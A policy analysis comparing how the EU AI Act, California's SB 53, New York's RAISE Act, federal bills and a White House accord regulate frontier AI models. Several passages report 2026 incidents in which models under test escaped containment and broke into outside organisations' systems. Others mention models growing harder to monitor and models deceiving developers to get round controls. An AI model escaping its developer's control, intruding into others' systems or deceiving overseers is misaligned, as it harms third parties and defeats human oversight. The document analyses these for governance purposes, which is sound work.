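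It seems better to give a separate regulator a reserve power that it would use only when a developer refused to cooperate. AISI could go on working with willing companies, which would know that the regulator could still get access to their models if they refused. Developers might still be less candid with AISI if its findings could lead to enforcement. Nobody knows how much less candid they would be, because Britain has never tried such a system. Because of the July accident, a law that made companies hand over dangerous models would also need to set security standards for the government's testers.

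## The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The European Union already has several of the powers that British MPs are asking for. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, force a model off the European market and fine the company. Most of the duties that these powers enforce had already applied for a year. In the summer of 2026, several companies' models broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model during testing.

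### What counts as systemic risk

Under the AI Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning it must come from what the most advanced models can do. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model into the products built on it.

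Suppose a model gives wrong advice about drug doses and hundreds of medical apps pass it on. The harm would spread widely enough to count as a systemic risk, but the mistake would also have to be related to the model's advanced abilities. The definition does not seem to cover a mistake that an ordinary model would make just as often. The European Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

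The extra duties apply when a model's training compute exceeds the Act's higher threshold or when the Commission designates the model, whether or not anyone has found a systemic risk in it.

### What every provider owes

Article 53 sets out the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk. The provider has to:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office;
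- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, which includes respecting owners who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

*Generally Speaking* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that models under a free and open-source licence are partly exempt. Their providers do not owe the first two duties if they publish the weights and some basic details, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. Models with systemic risk get no exemption. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative inside it.

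These duties mainly help companies that build on a model they cannot inspect, and copyright owners who cannot otherwise tell whether a developer has used their work. They do not require a provider to look for dangers or report accidents. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2025.

### What systemic risk adds

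The developer of a model with systemic risk must first notify the Commission within the two-week limit, which can start running before training ends. The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

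Article 55 does not specify how many days a developer has to report an incident, how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. Most of this detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

### From Article 55 to the code of practice

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright matter to every provider, while its chapter on safety and security is only for models with systemic risk. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*).

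Under the safety chapter, a developer starts by writing a safety framework. It must cover at least chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines levels of capability and plans safeguards for them. For cyberattacks, a model at one level might be able to find common flaws in software, while a model at a higher level could carry out a whole attack unaided. The developer then compares its test results with these levels, leaving a margin for error. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

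The developer decides what level of risk is acceptable but must justify the decision to the AI Office. This is probably the code's largest concession to the industry, though it is hard to see who else could have set the levels in 2025, when the science was so unsettled.

The framework must also name the people responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the process works. The developer must give the people doing these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

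By the time of release, the developer normally sends the AI Office a model report. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the developer thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer updates it when the risk changes materially, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless the developer can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The AI Office is working on a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence, which it discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational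 influence.

After release, the developer keeps collecting evidence, for example from users' reports, public forums and usage logs that protect privacy. It also gives some outside evaluators free access. If something goes badly wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| What the model was involved in | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
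| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline for the first report runs from when the developer learns that the model was involved. A security breach has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because an attack can still be spreading, so an early warning is more useful. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

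The code also goes further than the Act on reporting cybersecurity breaches. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage and disruption of critical infrastructure, but not breaches as such. A developer that had not signed the code could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in that caused no serious harm.

### Who signed and what it changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Meta refused to sign any of the code. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

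Meta must still meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the code's one by one. In its guidelines, the Commission also promises signatories more trust. Christoph notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. When the Commission fines a company, it must consider the company's commitments under the code, which could reduce the fine.

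Signing does not exempt a company from scrutiny, however. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and they were the two companies the Commission questioned most closely in the autumn of 2026.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks with the developer about problems, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these do not settle the matter, it can use its formal powers. The first four powers below come from *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, and the fine comes from Article 101.

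1. Request: the Commission asks for the developer's documentation, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance.
2. Evaluation: if the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the office tests the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
3. Corrective measure: the Commission tells the developer to comply with its basic duties or to reduce a serious risk.
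4. Withdrawal: the Commission has the developer restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.
5. Fine: the Commission can take up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. The Commission can fine a company for breaching its duties, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a corrective measure. It does not have to use its other powers first.

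The procedural rules the European Commission adopted in July make its power to evaluate models stronger than it first appears. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, as well as every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging, which British testers could arrange only with the developer's agreement.

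Article 93 lets the Commission directly order a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the provision granting this power does not mention Article 55. The Commission can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55. But on this wording, it can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model, which is its slowest and most technical procedure, and finding "serious and substantiated concern".

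Under its procedural rules, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case, including a ban on releasing a model, if it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. A company might challenge such an order in court because the power comes from those rules and not from the Act's own list of measures. Withdrawing an open-weight model also does little about copies that people have already downloaded.

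Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct at issue to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years.

A company can also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk. The Commission can make these binding and close the case, much as it does in competition cases. This could produce changes faster than years of litigation, provided the commitments are specific enough to check.

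### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office called each one a "simple request for information" and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company for ignoring that one.

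Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked developers how they stop people, or AI itself, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the companies. Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

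The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Such cases are easier to start because anyone can see whether a company has published a summary. It is much harder for the Commission to judge from outside whether a company's tests for biological weapons risks are adequate.

In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

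The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, these covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a trend AISI has also found in its own tests.

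Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the Act reach a model under test?

In July OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Anthropic disclosed that a model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model under test had entered three real companies' systems after finding information online and guessing login details (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

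The AI Act is a law about products. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that this "raises complex interpretive questions" for models that nobody has released. The objection rests on several passages of the Act:

- The definition of a general-purpose model excludes research, development and prototyping before release.
- IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, notes that Article 2(8) also puts such activities outside the Act's scope.
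- Article 2(6), which gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) quotes, excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research.

On this reading, a company that loses control of a model in its laboratory may have broken other laws, but not this one.

The Commission takes a much wider view. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". A spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Which side is right seems to depend a good deal on what the company has done with the model.

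If the model was already on the market when the company tested it, the Commission has a strong case, because the testing exclusions cover only what happens before release. If the company released the model afterwards, the Commission can argue that the release brings the model's whole history under the Act. The preamble supports this argument, since the research exclusion does not affect the duty to comply once a model is on the market. Article 55 also supports it, because it mentions risks from development. But the company might not have had a duty to report when the accident happened, and might never have one if it then cancelled the release.

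A model that the company never releases is the hardest case. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover such models. She quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face incident.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk. A company that used a very powerful model to write its own software could therefore fall under the Act.

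The argument is weaker for a model that the company has only tested. Under the Act, a system counts as put into service only if this happens in the EU, and OpenAI could argue that American staff used its research model on American computers. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, examines four ways to bring internal use under the Act. He also considers the objections and finds the exclusion for scientific research particularly complex.

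The exclusion for testing does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory. This exception is another possible way to bring a test that ends inside a real company's computers under the Act, but an accidental escape fits it poorly.

The Commission could avoid most of this argument by looking at the company's practices instead of the escaped model. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in Europe, and for those models they must have adequate security and a sound way of assessing risk. A break-out could be evidence that they do not. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, and the questions about changes in safety practice would suit such a case. This approach would bring the Commission closer to supervising the developer as an organisation,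 which Ball and Ramakrishnan have proposed for the United States.

Even so, a fine is uncertain. The Hugging Face incident happened in July, when OpenAI already had duties under the Act but the Commission's power to fine had not begun. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot penalise it for conduct before 2 August. Withdrawing a model achieves little if it was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut the model down and is using another. He thinks the powers that could prevent the next incident matter more, and suggests restricting models' internet access until the developer has solved the safety problems.

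### Staff and the reliance on developers' own reports

The AI Office has strong powers but few people to use them. Christoph wrote in May that the unit for models with systemic risk was small, and cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has to compete with AI companies for specialists, according to Bertuzzi, so it relies on the Scientific Panel and outside safety firms for some of its expertise. The UK's AISI has the specialists but lacks such powers.

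Qualified outside evaluators are also scarce, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage*. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with the developer or any other in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it may count against the people who know frontier models best, because developers often hire them too.

The office therefore depends heavily on what developers report. The developer calculates its own training compute, decides which risks are acceptable, runs most of the tests and judges whether an incident is serious. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, made this complaint and asked the EU to develop ways to verify developers' claims, especially about compute and test results. The signatories included several campaign groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

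OpenAI's record in 2026 supports them. The company reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but did not report an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission has admitted that the Act required a report.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the reporting duty. If companies can reasonably disagree about what to report, the AI Office will get most of its reports from the cautious ones.

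The AI Office has some other sources of information. Employees can use its confidential whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can report the model's provider through a separate channel. These channels require few resources and can reveal problems that a developer has not disclosed, but only if somebody notices the problem and is willing to report it. An evaluation with full access would be a much better check, but each one will occupy scarce specialists.

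The office's choice of cases therefore matters. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover fundamental rights and harms to society. She has a point, since the Act's definition of systemic risk includes them and the summer's incidents could easily take up all of the unit's time. But a model that breaks into outside systems during a test is also strong evidence that a developer's safeguards have failed, and the office will rarely get evidence that clear from a company's own documents.

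Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American business, as he said it had done with the EU's digital markets rules.

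## US state laws and federal voluntary commitments

The United States has no federal statute written for frontier models. California has a state law in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed another. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes this as a state-led approach "in the absence of federal legislation". At the federal level, the leading developers have signed voluntary commitments at the White House. The federal government had a binding rule for a little under fifteen months, but it depended on a presidential order that the next president cancelled.

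### The executive order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies had to report how they protected the training from theft and sabotage, who held the model's weights, and what testers found when they tried to make the model do something dangerous. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters had to report those too.

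A president normally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require information from industries that matter to national defence. This meant he didn't have to wait for Congress to pass a new law. The order let the government find out what a company was doing, but gave it no power to set a safety standard or stop a release. Critics also thought a military supply law was a strange basis for supervising chatbots.

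In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order that day. The reporting duty ended without a vote in Congress. A governor of California could not end SB 53 the same way, because only the legislature can repeal a statute.

### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. All these "frontier developers" must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

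"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A biased hiring tool is therefore outside the law, even if it harms many people.

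The framework must describe how the company decides that a model has become dangerously capable, which safeguards it then adds, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights, including from its own staff. But the law leaves the danger level and the safeguards to the company, which can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law mainly stops a company from quietly breaking its published commitments. Europe's code of practice goes further by making its signatories justify the level of risk they accept.

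The incident rule is narrower than it sounds. A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

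As worded, SB 53 probably does not require companies to report many of the accidents that have alarmed legislators this year. For example, if OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, OpenAI would have had to report it only if its models had also deceived the company about what they were doing and that deception pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe.

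### Models used only inside the company

California's law is much clearer than the EU's about models available only inside the company. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, and its framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people or software overseeing it. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house.

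Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request. The company must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to someone else, so a model that stays inside the company may never have one.

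The summary relies on the company's own assessment. If the office reads something alarming, it can pass some kinds of reports to other authorities, but SB 53 does not let it test the model or order the company to stop using it.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to keep them quiet. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and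 send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

An engineer who notices a danger outside their own work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports that a company has broken the law but not reports of dangers that break no law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer category, and far less for the leading developers. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so one that hid an incident would break the law without risking this fine.

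No enforcement case seems to have become public in the law's first eleven months. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers have filed any. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Even two or three incidents in the first summary would show that companies are reporting, but a summary with none would be hard to interpret because the law's definition of an incident excludes so much.

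### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, copy many of California's definitions almost word for word, including those of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that lawmakers dropped the earlier requirement for outside audits and the protection for whistleblowers.

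The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It differs from California's law mostly in deadlines and supervision:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after the developer discovers it | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that it happened |
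| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Registration of large developers | None | A statement of owners and contacts, renewed at least every two years |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who manage these risks | No |
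| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Under the registration rule, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed the statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, an unusual choice for AI safety. But the department already supervises banks and insurers continuously, and Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend something similar for frontier developers.

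The office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York's law could expand without another legislative vote. In California, a state department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. This difference may matter more than the shorter deadline.

### The attempts to override state law

Congress can preempt state laws, replacing them with a national rule. A president cannot do this alone, but he can put pressure on the states. Davis Wright Tremaine describes an order, signed by President Trump on 11 December 2025, that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", so that companies do not face "50 discordant State ones". Eight days later, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

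In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an attempt to restrict state AI laws. The office of Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, recalled that vote when the administration again raised federal preemption of state laws in 2026. That year the White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework for AI, which would need legislation to override those laws.

The argument has since moved from whether to have a national law to what it should contain. On 2 June OpenAI published a plan for "reverse federalism", which Khan (2026) describes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* as writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules on safety frameworks closely followed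 the state laws. The draft would not have overridden the state measures listed in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, including Illinois bill SB 315.

By 22 July the draft had become the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) shares much of its wording on catastrophic risk with California's law. But the bill would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while the June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The same commentary finds that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. California's law requires harm for every kind except deception, so the federal bill would cover more near misses. It would also create a public register of large frontier developers. House supporters present the bill as a uniform standard that would spare companies fifty different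 state standards.

In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would have put a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither California nor New York has the power to block unsafe models. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

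On 16 October Politico published Anthropic's own confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

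The court test is probably the bigger problem. A government that learns of a dangerous ability before release may have good evidence that the model could help someone make a weapon, but no evidence that anyone is about to make one. If "imminent" requires evidence that someone is about to act, the power would usually become available too late to be useful.

### Federal testing by consent

The federal government tests models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their models before and after release. Like Britain's AISI, it needs the developer's consent to see an unreleased model.

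CAISI needs no such consent to test open-weight models that are already public. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on the most secure of these models were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models it tested.

Trump added a second voluntary scheme in 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, companies may offer frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. There is no minimum period, so a company could apparently offer a model just one day before release. King & Spalding think the administration may yet impose some form of review before launch.

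In August, Senator Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for deciding when a model threatens national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*). They were reacting to how officials had treated models from Anthropic and OpenAI. No statute defines what the government may ask of a company in this position, and the company has no clear way to challenge a decision. Even people who dislike regulation have reason to see this as a problem with informal supervision.

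Two Senate bills would make testing compulsory. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced the first, the Secure AI Development Act, in July. It would give the National Security Agency access to each covered model at least 21 days before release. The agency could not block a release or make the developer fix the problems it found, so the bill would differ from the British approach only by adding a right of access.

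The second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, was introduced by Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat). It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join an Energy Department programme and give the department whatever it requests, including code, training data and weights. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fine at $1 million or more per day, whereas California caps its fine at $1 million per violation. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

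### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

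1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else.

On paper, the accord goes further than the state laws in two ways. Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit; California only requires large developers to explain how they use third parties and how much outside evaluators were involved with each model. The accord also directly mentions unintended hacking, which the states' incident rules mostly don't cover unless the harm is enormous.

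But the accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

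On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to approve an AI safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, without a formal vote. A single senator can block such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, did so, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate never voted on the bill, so nobody knows whether a majority supported it.

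The administration then set up a Super Intelligence Force to work with the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published these:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces a timetable for technical controls.
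- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of its board committee.

The auditors will thus be hired a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every date and still have no completed audit a year from now. The dates are still useful because anyone can ask in January whether a company has named an auditor.

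An auditor's independence is harder to check. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they examine. The accord asks for an independent auditor, but no public body is responsible for judging whether the companies have chosen one.

### The FTC's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can investigate a developer without an AI statute. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.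 Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs models, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models and no auditor does, it may be deceiving them. A public promise, including one in a published safety framework, can therefore acquire some legal force even when the document containing it isn't legally binding.

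The ban on deceptive practices is a limited form of safety law. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It has to obtain an order first, and then fines the company if it breaks the order. The ban also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since a vague promise is harder to break. The FTC would struggle to use a consumer protection law against a dangerous model that no consumer has used.

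### The case for federal restraint and the case against it

The administration argues that the companies know the technology and that Washington should help them win. Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump has said that the firms should police themselves and vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. At the signing, Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a commercial case for this approach: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." If he is right, companies will pay for safety because customers demand it.

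Speed is a better argument for restraint than either of these. The six companies agreed on deadlines just over nine weeks after signing the accord. The RAISE Act will take effect about eighteen months after the legislature first voted on it, and lawmakers rewrote it in the meantime. A rule about testing methods could easily be out of date by the time it applied.

The companies moved quickly partly because they agreed to little that would inconvenience them. They set no deadline for completing an audit and accepted no penalty. The promise also depends on people inside the companies being able to stop a release, and recent evidence on that is discouraging. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other organisations. An internal team, the accord's second layer, would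 not have helped much if the executives had ignored it too. An independent board committee might have helped if the warnings had reached it.

Supporters of safety rules also reject the idea that such rules would make the US lose the AI race to China. Warner argued in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country can have stronger safeguards without losing the race. This seems right for the rules now in force, since publishing a framework and reporting a disaster cost very little compared with training a frontier model. A power to block releases could cost a company far more, so the administration's worry deserves an answer in that case.

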